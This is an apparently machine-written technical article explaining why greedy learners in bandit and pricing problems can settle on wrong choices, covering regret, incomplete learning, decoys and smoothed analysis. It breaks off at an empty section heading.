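# Exploration versus exploitation in sequential decisions: when learning from past data alone fails

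## The decision problem and three kinds of learner

The exploration–exploitation trade-off arises when a person or a program makes the same kind of choice many times and learns what the options are worth only by choosing them. Exploitation means taking the option that looks best on current evidence, and exploration means taking an option to learn from the result, even if another looks better. The study of such problems dates to the 1930s, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012). The original application was medical trials, which have to produce useful data about a treatment while harming as few patients as possible. The same trade-off now arises in web advertising, online pricing, film recommendations and robot control.

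A learner can also skip exploration and keep choosing whichever option looks best given the data it already has. This takes fewer resources, is often safer, and in some settings performs just as well in the long run. In others, the learner settles on a worse option and never recovers.

### The bandit problem

Suppose a woman moves to a new city and eats out every Friday. After a few months she has a favourite restaurant, and each week she can go back there or try somewhere new. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, an article on learning in children, uses much the same example to distinguish two kinds of return. The old restaurant gives her a good meal but no new information, while a new one gives her information at the risk of a worse meal. Trying somewhere new makes little sense if she is leaving next week, but if she is staying for twenty years, it is worth risking a bad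 dinner to find a better favourite.

The bandit problem is a simplified version of this. A learner faces K options, called *arms*, for T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a payoff drawn at random from that arm's distribution. The distributions are fixed, and the learner does not know them. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the name to a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. For a news site, the arms are headlines, and the payoff is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. For a doctor running a trial, the arms are treatments, and the payoff is a score of how well the patient does. Restaurants fit the model less well, because their quality and the diner's tastes can change.

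Often the learner sees some information before it chooses, such as a reader's location or a patient's age, called the *context*. An action may work well in some contexts and badly in others, so the learner looks for a good *policy*, a rule for which action to take in each context. For example, a policy for choosing dinner might be to have noodles when alone and pizza with the children.

The usual yardstick is *regret*, the expected payoff that the learner loses, summed over rounds, compared with always choosing the best arm. Slivkins writes it as

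R(T) = μ\* · T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where μ(a) is the average payoff of arm a, a₁ to a_T are the arms that the learner chose in rounds 1 to T, and μ\* is the average payoff of the best arm. If the best arm pays 0.6 on average and the learner spends 1,000 rounds on an arm that pays 0.5, its regret is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. Note that the formula counts averages, not the payoffs that actually came up, so a bad night at the best restaurant adds nothing. Which arms the learner picks does depend on luck, and researchers therefore mostly study expected regret, the average over everything that chance might have done.

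The growth rate of regret matters most. *Linear* regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner loses as much per round around round one million as it did near the start. *Sublinear* regret grows more slowly, so the average loss per round goes to zero. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) sets sublinear regret as the goal for any bandit algorithm.

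The learner never sees μ(a) itself. It has only the average of the payoffs that arm a has produced so far, and ten payoffs are much weaker evidence than ten thousand. A *confidence interval* puts a number on the difference: it is a range around an estimate that probably contains the true value and narrows as data accumulate. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Slivkins uses a range that extends

√(2 ln T / n)

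on either side of the average after n tries. The true average lies inside it with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴. In a problem of 100,000 rounds this comes to about 0.48 either way after 100 tries of an arm and about 0.048 after 10,000. By this standard, which is deliberately cautious, a learner needs roughly 9,200 tries of each arm before the ranges of a 0.6 arm and a 0.5 arm stop overlapping. After a single try the range is wider than the whole scale from 0 to 1, so one try settles nothing.

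### Seeing one outcome or all of them

On Friday night the woman knows how her own dinner was, but not how dinner elsewhere would have been. Researchers call this *bandit feedback*. Under *full feedback*, the learner finds out after every round what reward each arm would have given. Slivkins's example is an investor who puts one dollar into one stock each morning and can look up the change in every stock by evening. Pricing gives the learner more than bandit feedback but less than full feedback. A customer who buys a song at one price would also have bought it at any lower price, and a customer who refuses would have refused any higher one, so each visit reveals something about prices the shop did not offer.

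Whether exploration is useful depends on the type of feedback. The investor loses no information by always buying the stock that looks best, because the evening's data are the same whichever stock was bought that morning. If two arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, a learner with full feedback has 1,000 results from each after 1,000 rounds, and the chance that the worse arm still has the higher average is a few in a million. With bandit feedback, the learner sees results only from the arm it chooses, so a wrong estimate can keep it from collecting the data that would correct the error.

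### Batch, greedy and exploring learners

A *batch learner* chooses a course of action from a fixed set of past data and collects nothing more. For example, a hospital might derive a treatment rule from ten years of records and then apply it without revising it. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the word "offline" because "batch" can also describe a learner that updates on one block of data and then collects another. Earlier writers called that "growing" batch learning and the kind defined here "pure". *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the classical aim as a final decision rule, with later correction outside the objective. There are good reasons to accept that limit. For example, Levine and colleagues point out that a half-trained policy cannot be tried out on patients.

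A *greedy learner* keeps adding the results of its own choices to its data but always picks what looks best now. The simplest version computes each arm's average payoff after every round and plays the arm with the highest average. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, show how a crowd of customers can also act as one greedy learner. Each customer reads the reviews, buys what looks best and leaves a review for the next, and has little reason to try a doubtful product for the benefit of strangers.

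An *exploring learner* sometimes chooses an arm to gain information. A simple one picks an arm at random in, say, one round out of twenty. A more sophisticated one ranks arms by the top of their confidence intervals (*optimism*), which favors arms with few tries because their intervals are wider. Batch learners often rank by the bottom instead (*pessimism*), since they will get no chance to correct an overestimate.

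The greedy learner and the exploring learner both receive new data and update in every round, but the greedy learner never chooses an arm to gain information. It chooses only for payoff, so it learns nothing about an arm it has stopped preferring, and extra rounds bring more results from the arm it already prefers. Some learners combine the two approaches. For example, a learner that tries every arm fifty times and then commits to the one with the best results explores at first and exploits from then on.

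### One trial of each arm

A greedy learner can go wrong even with only two arms. In this example, the better arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, the other gives 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. The learner tries each arm once, then from round three onwards plays whichever has the higher average. The first two trials have four possible outcomes.

| Better arm shows | Other arm shows | Probability | What the greedy learner does |
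|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | stays with the better arm for ever |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | stays with the worse arm for ever |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | starts from a tie and may settle on either |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | starts from a tie and settles on whichever pays first |

Suppose the first try of each arm gives 0 for the better arm and 1 for the worse one. The worse arm's record then contains at least one success, so its average after n tries is at least 1/n, which is always above the better arm's average of 0. The greedy learner therefore picks the worse arm in every later round. After a million rounds, it has estimated the worse arm's average to about three decimal places but still has only one observation of the better arm.

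Each of those rounds costs 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 in expected payoff. Since the learner lands in this position with probability 0.2, its expected regret is at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per round, for ever, or at least 200 over 10,000 rounds. The regret is linear. (The average hides very different fates: one learner in five loses 0.1 in every round, while three in ten never play the worse arm again after the trial.)

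The true figure is higher, because the learner can also settle on the worse arm after a tie. If both arms show 0 and the learner breaks ties with a fair coin, the worse arm is the first to give a reward with probability 0.5/(0.6 + 0.5), or 5/11. That adds about 0.09 to the chance of settling on the worse arm for good and raises the minimum loss to about 0.029 per round. A batch learner with the same two observations does worse still, because it has to commit at once. If it also breaks ties with a coin, it commits to the worse arm with probability 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. The greedy learner's extra data help it only in the tied cases. A learner that picked at random in one round out of twenty would try the better arm about 250 times in 10,000 rounds even after the unluckiest start, which is usually enough to put the better arm ahead.

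Banihashem and colleagues describe a version of this example as the classic argument for exploring. Foster and Rakhlin use a variant in which the worse arm always gives a reward of 1/2 and the better arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4. After one trial of each, the greedy learner permanently drops the better arm with probability 1/4, so this failure doesn't require an unusually good result from the worse arm. They attribute the failure to partial feedback, since the same greedy rule does well when the learner sees every arm's result in every round. They also conclude that a learner should never discard an arm that might be the best after only a few tries.

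A longer trial period makes the trap rarer but does not remove it. With five tries of each arm, the better arm still returns only zeros in about one run in a hundred. Unless the other arm has also failed all five times, the greedy learner then never tries the better arm again. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) makes this argument for any fixed number of first trials. Banihashem and colleagues stress, however, that when the problem has a suitable structure, learners who only exploit can find the best arm, sometimes as fast as any learner could.

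### What past data can lack

In the two-arm example, the only thing missing is more tries of the better arm. Real records can lack other things too.

The most obvious gap in past data is options that nobody tried. Levine and colleagues observe that if a dataset contains no examples of the high-reward part of a problem, finding that part may be impossible, because a batch learner cannot explore. Rarely tried options are nearly as much of a problem. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of medical uses, warns that an algorithm may recommend rare treatments precisely where the records provide the least support. *Coverage* is the extent to which a dataset contains the situations and actions that would arise under a good policy, and a very large dataset can have poor coverage. To judge a new treatment policy from old records, an analyst relies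 mainly on cases in which doctors acted as the policy would have. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) notes that the effective sample is very commonly only a small fraction of the patients on file.

Records can also omit the reasons behind past choices. Zhao writes that the sickest patients in intensive care get different treatments for reasons that the record captures incompletely. Suppose doctors reserve a strong drug for patients who look very ill to them but do not record that judgment. Patients on the drug will die more often, and a learner that compares average outcomes will rank the drug last even if it saves lives. More records of the same kind will make the wrong answer look more certain. Statistics alone cannot establish that an analysis has accounted for every such reason, so *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational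 Health Settings* calls for expert knowledge of the field as well.

Finally, the world may have changed since the data were collected. Patient populations, staffing and standards of care all shift, so a treatment's results from ten years ago may no longer hold, even at the same hospital. A batch learner cannot detect these changes. A greedy learner can detect changes in the arm it is playing, but it will not find out if an arm it abandoned early has since improved.

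### When actions change the situation

In a bandit, a choice produces a payoff and does not affect the situation in later rounds. In many other problems it does, as when a doctor who gives fluids now changes the blood pressure she will have to treat in an hour. *Reinforcement learning* covers these problems. At each step the learner observes the current situation, or state, takes an action, receives a payoff and moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the action. The aim is to find a policy with the highest total payoff over the whole sequence. A bandit is the special case with a single state. Exploration is harder with many states because the learner must reach a state before it can learn what an action is worth there, and this may take several steps with no payoff. If it never tries an action, it may miss the states that action leads to as well as the payoff. For a batch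 learner, a policy that departs from past behaviour can also lead to states that are rare in the data, where its estimates are unreliable and one error leads to the next.

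## Proofs that a learner who only exploits can get stuck

In the two-arm example, the greedy learner stayed with the worse arm partly because playing one arm revealed nothing about the other. In many real problems, one choice does give information about others. A shop that learns how a product sells at one price can infer something about other prices, because sales usually fall as the price rises. Even with this information, a learner that never explores often gets stuck, and a pricing example with a little algebra shows why.

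### A wrong price that looks right

Suppose a shop sells 10 − p units a day on average at price p. Its average daily income is p(10 − p), which peaks at 25 when the price is 5. The owner knows that average sales fall linearly as the price rises, but she doesn't know the slope or intercept. She is a greedy learner, so each evening she fits a line to all her sales so far, and the next day she charges the price that would maximize income if that line were correct.

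Now suppose she comes to believe that the line is 14 − (7/3)p. The best price for a line a − bp is a/(2b), which here is 3, so she charges 3 and expects to sell 14 − 7 = 7 a day. The true line also gives 10 − 3 = 7, so her average sales match her expectation and she keeps the price. She earns 21 a day when she could earn 25, and no amount of sales data at a price of 3 will reveal this. The two lines differ at every other price. At 5, she would sell 5 a day on average instead of the 2.3 she expects, so a week at that price would expose the mistake. But she expects to earn only 11.7 a day at 5, so she sees no reason to try it.

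The same construction works at other prices. Take any price q between 0 and 10 and let s = 10 − q be the true average sales there. The line

sales = 2s − (s/q) · p

predicts s at price q, which is correct, and its best price is q.

| Price charged | True average sales | Line that makes this price look best | Daily income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 − 4p | 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 14 − (7/3)p | 21 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 − 1.5p | 24 |
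| 5 | 5 | 10 − p (the true line) | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 − (2/3)p | 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 − 0.25p | 16 |

The owner needs some bad luck to end up in one of the wrong rows. Suppose she spends one day at a price of 2 and one day at 4, where average sales are 8 and 6 (in hundreds, so that fractions make sense). If she sells exactly those amounts, she finds the true line and charges 5 from the third day on. To arrive at 14 − (7/3)p, she has to sell about 9.3 at a price of 2 and 4.7 at a price of 4. If daily sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, a drop at least that steep happens about three times in a hundred. With 25 days at each price, it would almost never happen, though she could still make smaller errors.

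The seller also recovers from many misleading starts. If she sells 7.5 units and then 6.5, her estimated demand line is 8.5 − 0.5p and she charges 8.5. She expects to sell 4.25 units but sells about 1.5, so she revises the line at once. An error lasts only if her estimated line crosses the true one at the price she chooses from it.

After that, random variation in sales will keep moving her price slightly, but she learns very little from such small changes. To tell a slope of −7/3 from a slope of −1 by comparing sales at 3.00 and 3.05, she would need about 1,800 days at each price.

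### Incomplete learning in control and pricing

Economists call this outcome *incomplete learning*. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, trace the term to Michael Rothschild's 1974 work on sellers who plan ahead optimally but discount future income. They use it for greedy learners whose estimates settle on a wrong value. Researchers in this area call the greedy rule *certainty equivalence* because the learner treats its current estimate as certain.

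The first proof came from a related problem, in which the learner adjusts an input to bring an output to a known target, as when a doctor adjusts a dose to reach a target blood pressure. The doctor does not know the line that connects dose to pressure, so after each reading she estimates it from the data so far and gives the dose that should hit the target. In 1976 Anderson and Taylor simulated a rule of this kind, saw the estimates approach the true values, and conjectured that they always would. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, disproved the conjecture by finding cases in which, with positive probability, the input goes to the end of its allowed range and stays there.

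A learner can get stuck just because its fitted slope has the wrong sign. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure, but a few odd early readings make it look as though the drug raises it. The doctor is already giving the maximum dose, and the patient's pressure is below target. According to her fitted line, a higher dose would bring it up, but she can't go higher, so she repeats the maximum. Every new reading then comes from the same dose, so the estimated slope still depends on those early readings.

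A doctor can settle on the wrong dose only at the edge of the range. If she settles on a dose inside the range and the readings match her line, they are at the target, because that is what her line predicts. Her dose is therefore right, even if her line is wrong everywhere else. den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, point out that a seller has no such protection. The seller does not know the target in advance. The shop owner can see that she takes in 21 a day, but not that she could take in 25. In both problems, acting on any of infinitely many false lines produces results that match the line, but this leads to a wrong decision only in pricing.

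Den Boer and Zwart also proved that a greedy seller can fail. Their seller faces linear demand with normally distributed noise, starts with any two different prices, and cannot charge more than a maximum price, which is above the best price. With positive probability, the seller charges the maximum in every period from the third on. This can happen if early sales at low prices are so poor that demand hardly seems to depend on price. They concede that the probability may be very small, and that a manager who saw the price stuck at the maximum would raise the maximum. However, their simulations suggest that prices can also settle inside the allowed range, and that the price they settle on is wrong with probability one. Keskin and Zeevi later proved that a learner can get stuck even without a price ceiling. In their model, the learner's estimates and decisions drift towards a point where results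 carry no information about the unknown quantity.

How likely is a seller to get stuck? Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, the working version of a 2012 article in *Management Science*, worked it out exactly for a simple case. A seller offers a price to one customer after another, and each customer buys or doesn't. The seller knows that the chance of a sale follows one of two lines:

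- steep: 1.4 − 0.9p, for which the best price is 0.78
- flat: 0.8 − 0.3p, for which the best price is 1.33

The seller starts with a probability for each line, updates it by Bayes' rule after every customer, and charges the price that maximises expected income from the next one. The two lines cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50% chance of a sale. Suppose the seller gives the flat line a probability of two thirds. The weighted average of the two lines is then 1 − 0.5p, for which the best price is exactly 1. At that price a sale is equally likely under either line, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes the seller's probabilities. The seller therefore charges 1 forever and loses about 8% of the attainable income if the steep line is true, or about 6% if the flat one is.

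A seller can get stuck without starting at a belief of exactly two thirds. Harrison and colleagues proved that, with two straight lines, the seller's belief can never jump over that value. As the belief nears two thirds, the price nears 1, each sale becomes less informative, and the belief moves in smaller steps. A seller who starts at 50:50 therefore ends either stuck at two thirds or at zero, correctly certain that the line is steep. Averaged over both possible truths, a Bayesian's belief tomorrow equals the belief today. So if P is the chance of getting stuck, 0.5 = P × 2/3, and P is 0.75. The seller is certain to get stuck if the flat line is true, and has a one-half chance of getting stuck if the steep line is true.

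In 10,000 simulated runs of this example, the average loss was 14.5 customers' worth of ideal income after 250 customers and 27.4 after 500, so it was still growing at nearly the same rate. With a different pair of curves, the greedy price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changes, skipping the crossing point at 0.95. That seller quickly learns which curve is true, and the loss levels off at about 4 customers' worth. The loss also stayed low, at about 7 customers' worth even after 10,000 customers, when Harrison and colleagues barred the seller in the straight-line example from charging within 0.2 of the crossing price.

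### Two unrelated arms and a longer trial

All of these sellers start with very little data. The opening example of two unrelated arms had the same weakness, because it requires every early try of the better arm to fail, which soon becomes extremely unlikely. If the better arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55, the chance that it gives nothing in 100 tries is below one in 10³⁴. A reader could conclude that a decent trial period solves the problem.

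*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023), the forerunner of the 2026 paper on reviewing customers, showed that it doesn't. In its model, two products are on sale. Each yields 0 or 1 with a fixed probability, and results for one give no information about the other. Customers start with N results for each product and choose in turn, seeing all earlier results. If they always pick the product with the higher average, the crowd again acts as one greedy learner. Banihashem and colleagues asked how often every customer picks the worse product.

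With payoffs of 0.55 and 0.5 and N = 100, the average of 100 results is typically off by about 0.05, which equals the gap between the products. The better product therefore starts with the lower average in about one case in four. Its average then stays the same because nobody is buying it, and the error becomes permanent if the worse product's average never falls below it.

To make this precise, the proof sets a threshold roughly 1/√N below the worse product's true payoff. Two things then have to happen.

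- After the trial, the better product's average is below the bar. When the gap is no larger than about 1/√N, this takes only a modest piece of bad luck, and its probability does not shrink as N grows.
- The worse product's average never falls below the bar, however many customers buy it. The chance of this is roughly proportional to the distance between its true payoff and the bar, so it is about 1/√N.

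A random walk shows where the proportion in the second item comes from. Someone who steps forward with probability 0.55 and back with probability 0.45 has about an 18% chance of never falling behind the starting point. With probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, the drift is a tenth as large, and the chance falls to about a tenth of its earlier value, or 2%.

The two events concern different products, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply. The chance of permanent failure is therefore at least a constant times 1/√N. The real chance can be much higher, because the proof requires the worse product's average to stay above the bar from its first result, although customers only start choosing once N results are in.

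The floor on the failure probability applies only when the gap Δ between the products is small, and it shrinks exponentially once N is well above 1/Δ². For a gap of 0.1, that threshold is around 100 tries of each product, and a trial several times as long will make failure rare. But a learner who has not yet found the better option does not know Δ, so any trial length it chooses will be too short for some gaps. Such gaps cause only a small loss per customer, but the loss continues indefinitely. With a gap of 0.1 and a failure probability of one in ten, the crowd loses an average of 0.01 per customer.

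### Confidence, pessimism and a few optimists

Customers might do better if they allowed for uncertainty instead of trusting raw averages. Banihashem and colleagues therefore let each customer rate a product anywhere in a confidence interval that extends

√(η / n)

on either side of the average after n results, where η (eta) sets how wide the interval is. With η = 2 the interval contains the true payoff at least 96% of the time. Customers may be optimistic, pessimistic, swayed by recent reviews or partly random, and each may behave differently. As long as η stays fixed while the number of customers grows, the chance of permanent failure has a floor that does not depend on how many customers come. The loss is linear.

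Raising η widens the intervals and quickly makes failure rarer, but no fixed η rules it out. For the better product to lose even at the top of its interval, its average has to fall short by several times √(η/N), or about √η standard deviations up to a constant. The chance of such a shortfall shrinks exponentially in η. Standard exploring algorithms avoid the problem by widening the interval with the number of rounds T. The interval in Slivkins's textbook corresponds to η = 2 ln T, which is about 23 for 100,000 rounds. At that width, failure is so unlikely that the total loss grows only with the logarithm of T.

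Pessimism does not help. Customers who rate each product by the bottom of its interval penalise products with few results. The neglected product has few results, and its penalty stays the same while the penalty on the popular product shrinks with every sale. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the lower bound on the failure probability is of the same order, 1/√N, as for customers who use plain averages. This holds however pessimistic the customers are, and even if they differ, provided that N is large compared with η and the gap is small. Pessimism can protect a batch learner from an overrated option, but it makes a learner that keeps choosing avoid the option that it most needs to try again.

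A minority of optimists can help everyone learn, because everybody sees their results. Suppose each customer independently has at least a 5% probability of rating products by the top of the interval, and the rest behave in any way that their intervals allow. Whenever the better product has been unlucky, the optimists keep returning to it until the others have enough data to see that it is better. In the bound that Banihashem and colleagues prove, having so few optimists multiplies the loss from learning by 20, but that loss does not grow with the number of customers. The bound also includes a term equal to the number of customers times a factor that falls exponentially in η, up to a constant. With moderate optimists this term is small but still grows linearly, and it becomes negligible only if the optimists' intervals are of the log T kind.

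### Decoys

Banihashem and colleagues deliberately study products where data on one gives no information about the others, unlike the shop, where sales at one price help predict sales at other prices. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) covers the whole range between these cases. The learner starts with a list of possible *payoff functions*, each of which gives an average payoff for every arm, and exactly one of which is true. In the shop, the list would contain every straight demand line, converted to income at each price. The greedy learner picks the function that best fits its data by least squares, then plays the arm with the highest payoff under that function.

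A *decoy* is a false function on the list that ranks the wrong arm first but gives the correct average payoff for that arm. The line 14 − (7/3)p is a decoy because it makes 3 look like the best price and correctly predicts an income of 21 at that price.

A problem is *self-identifiable* if it has no decoys. This means that for every arm that is not the best, knowing its exact reward is enough to show that it is not the best, because every function on the list that gives the arm that reward gives some other arm a higher one. Suppose two arms have rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. If the learner knows that the rewards add up to 1.1, then once it discovers that the second arm's reward is 0.5, it can work out that the first arm's is 0.6, so there is no decoy. If it knows nothing about how the arms are related, the list also includes a function with rewards of 0.4 and 0.5, which is a decoy.

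Slivkins and colleagues prove that these definitions settle the matter when the list is finite. Suppose there are K arms, the learner starts with T₀ rounds of trial data, and Γ (gamma) is the smallest non-zero difference between the true payoff of any arm and what another function on the list gives for it. If there is no decoy, the greedy learner's expected regret after t rounds is at most

T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t)

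whatever the trial data were. (O(log t) stands for something that grows no faster than a constant times log t.) If there is a decoy and the trial consists of one try of each arm, then with some positive probability P the learner plays the decoy's favourite arm in every round after the trial. Its expected regret is then at least

(t − T₀) · P · (true payoff of the best arm − true payoff of the decoy's arm)

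which is linear in t.

In outline, the success half holds because a learner that plays a worse arm often enough sees an average payoff for it within Γ/2 of the true one. Any function that gives the arm a wrong payoff is off by at least Γ, so it now fits worse than the true function. The remaining functions all give the arm its correct payoff and, without a decoy, all rank another arm higher, so the learner stops playing it.

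To prove the failure half, Slivkins and colleagues define two events that together cause the learner to get stuck. Here Γ is the smallest non-zero difference between the decoy and any other function on the list.

- *A misleading trial.* For every arm except the decoy's favourite, the single trial result comes within Γ/2 of the payoff that the decoy gives.
- *A steady average.* The running average of the favourite arm stays within Γ/2 of its true payoff in every round after the trial.

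Since the decoy is right about its favourite arm, every average the learner holds is now within Γ/2 of the decoy's value for that arm. On each arm, any other function on the list either agrees with the decoy or is more than Γ/2 from the average, so none can fit as well overall. The learner therefore picks the decoy and plays its favourite arm, and the same argument applies in the next round. The two events are independent because they involve different arms, and each has positive probability.

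In the shop, a misleading trial is one in which sales at every price except 3 look like the false line. At a price of 5, for example, sales on the trial day would have to be about 2.3, although they average 5. After that, ordinary luck at a price of 3 is enough to keep the owner stuck, because the true and false lines give the same average sales there.

The greedy learner's successes under this theorem are weak evidence that it is a good algorithm. Slivkins and colleagues show that, without decoys, any algorithm achieves sublinear regret if it stops playing an arm once it is confident of the arm's average reward and confident that the arm is not the best. They conclude that the greedy learner fails on every problem that is not easy in this sense. The theorem also extends to problems with contexts, where the condition for a decoy is more demanding. The decoy must give the correct average reward,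 in every context, for the arm chosen by the policy that is optimal under the decoy.

Tehrani, Zhai and Zhao (2012), in *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty*, had already found a case without decoys. Their seller has a finite list of possible demand curves, picks whichever is most likely given the sales so far, and charges the best price for that curve. They prove that the total loss stays bounded if the curves give different chances of a sale at each candidate best price. The two lines of Harrison and colleagues meet this condition. The chances of a sale are 70% and 57% at a price of 0.78, and 20% and 40% at 1.33, so a seller who always prices for the likelier line learns from every customer. A seller who averages the two lines also only exploits, but usually doesn't learn which is right. That seller can end up charging 1, a price that neither line recommends, where both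 lines give the same chance of a sale and further sales provide no information.

### Why most structured problems have decoys

Researchers normally study richer lists than this one of two lines, and in those Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost every possible truth.

*Linear bandits* are the standard example. Each arm is a combination of settings, and its payoff is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Suppose a web page has two settings, each either +1 or −1, and the true weights are 0.6 and 0.2. The best arm is (+1, +1), which pays 0.8 relative to some baseline. Flipping the setting with the smallest weight gives a decoy, (+1, −1), which pays 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. False weights of 0.3 and −0.1 would make the decoy the best arm and give it the same payoff, 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A learner that plays only the decoy therefore can't tell the false weights from the true ones. The construction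 works for any number of settings from two upwards, except when the flipped arm pays close to zero or less.

Contexts can fix this if they vary enough from round to round. The learner then sees even a single policy under many different combinations, which can determine all the weights.

*Lipschitz bandits* assume only that similar arms have similar payoffs, with a known limit on how fast payoffs can change. Decoys are even easier to find here. Suppose a café rates its coffee from 0 to 1 and knows that one degree of water temperature changes the rating by at most 0.05. The best rating is 0.8 at 93 degrees, but the café brews at 88 degrees and gets 0.6. The decoy is a tent-shaped payoff function that peaks at 0.6 at 88 degrees and falls by 0.05 per degree on both sides until it reaches 0. It respects the limit and matches the true payoff at 88 degrees, but it makes 88 degrees the best temperature.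 Every suboptimal arm with a payoff above zero has a decoy of this shape. Adding contexts does not help much, because results in one context still provide little information about distant ones.

The third family consists of curves described by polynomials, such as income as a function of price. Slivkins and colleagues build the decoy for these curves by shifting the true curve one small step to the left, then lowering it until its new peak touches the true curve. The learner gets stuck right next to the best arm, so its regret is linear, but the loss per round may be trivial. We therefore can't infer from the existence of a decoy how much a stuck learner loses, because that depends on the payoffs.

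### How much the proofs establish

The theorem of Slivkins and colleagues says for certain whether linear regret can occur, but it is a poor guide to how often a learner will get stuck. The guaranteed failure probability is

e^(−O(K/Γ²))

With ten arms and Γ = 0.1, the exponent is a constant times 1,000. No business would worry about a failure probability that small, and expected regret is linear even if only one learner in a billion fails and the rest do perfectly. But the formula is a lower bound for every problem with a decoy, and the probability can be much higher in particular problems. In the example with payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5 and one try of each arm, the greedy learner gets permanently stuck on the worse arm at least 29% of the time. For the seller with two demand lines, the figure was 75%.

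The amount of early data also matters. In this theorem, a learner succeeds if its regret is sublinear whatever the trial data, and fails if its regret is linear for some trial data. The proof uses a single try of each arm. A learner that starts with thousands of results for every arm may face a problem with decoys and still almost never encounter one. Banihashem and colleagues track how the risk falls as N grows, but only for unrelated arms.

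The full theorem also requires finitely many arms, contexts and payoff functions. The usual linear and Lipschitz problems allow infinitely many functions, so Slivkins and colleagues round the values to a grid before they apply it. They also prove a partial result for infinite lists of functions with finitely many arms, using a margin ε. The greedy learner succeeds if knowing a worse arm's payoff to within ε is enough to rule the arm out. It fails with positive probability if there is a decoy such that every function within ε of it is also on the list. In the second case, the best-fitting function may change in every round while the learner keeps choosing the same arm. The result does not settle problems that meet neither condition for a given ε, although a smaller ε may settle them. It also does not cover the shop, which has a continuous range of prices, but the proof by den Boer and Zwart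 covers a seller of that kind.

Slivkins and colleagues also assume that the true payoff function is on the learner's list. If the owner fits straight lines but real demand is curved, neither half of the theorem applies.

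## Conditions under which exploiting alone is enough

The shop owner stays at the wrong price because every day is the same. She charges 3, sells what she expects to sell, and sees no reason to change. If her customers changed from day to day, her best guess would lead her to different prices, and some of the results would contradict her false line. Researchers have found several kinds of problem in which something similar gives a greedy learner the information it needs without deliberate exploration.

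### Customers who differ

Suppose a news site shows each visitor one of two articles. Two features, each from −1 to 1, measure how well an article's topic and length suit the visitor. The payoff, relative to some baseline, is a weighted sum of the two, with true weights of 0.6 for topic and 0.2 for length. The site wrongly believes the weights are 0.3 and −0.1, the same false belief that trapped the learner in the web-page example.

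| Visitor | Article | Topic, length | Payoff the site expects | True average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 1, 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| First | B | 1, −1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second | A | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Second | B | 0.4, −0.8 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The site shows B to the first visitor and gets 0.40, which matches its estimate. If every visitor were like the first, it would always show B. For the second visitor, A has the higher estimate, so the site shows A, and the average result is 0.58 instead of 0.25. These two results determine both weights. The topic weight minus the length weight is 0.4, and 0.9 times the topic weight plus 0.2 times the length weight is 0.58, so the topic weight is 0.6 and the length weight is 0.2. Real payoffs are noisy, so the site needs many visitors of each kind, but it doesn't need to show anyone an article with a lower estimate.

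Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, proved that very little variety is enough. In their model an opponent who has watched the learner so far picks the features of every arm, and chance then shifts each feature by a small random amount with standard deviation σ. If one set of weights governs all arms, as on the news site, the greedy learner needs no initial data, and its regret after T rounds with d features is with high probability at most of the order of

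√(T·d) / σ²

up to logarithmic factors. This is sublinear, so the traps that catch a greedy learner in this setting depend on an exact arrangement of features that a small disturbance destroys. The price of small disturbances is time: if σ halves, the learner needs sixteen times as many rounds to get the same guarantee on its loss per round. The shifts also have to be real. In the model the payoff depends on the shifted features, so random errors in recording a visitor's interests would not help.

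Even when the greedy learner has a low regret bound, a learner that explores might do better. In *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020) compared the greedy learner with every other possible algorithm on the same problem. They assumed linear payoffs with shared weights, random shifts in the features, and a learner that receives its data in small batches. Under these assumptions, the greedy learner's regret, averaged over a prior distribution for the true weights, matches that of the best algorithm up to logarithmic factors.

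The proof shows that the greedy learner's records can be used to simulate any other algorithm, slowed down by some factor Y. Because payoffs are linear, a weighted sum of results for articles the site showed has the same average as the result for an article it did not show. The sum is noisier than a direct observation, but a large enough batch reduces the noise. After t rounds, the greedy learner therefore has at least as much information as the other algorithm had after t/Y rounds. Since it always acts on that information, it does at least as well as the other algorithm did at that point. The guarantee is weaker when the shifts are smaller.

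### Separate weights for each arm

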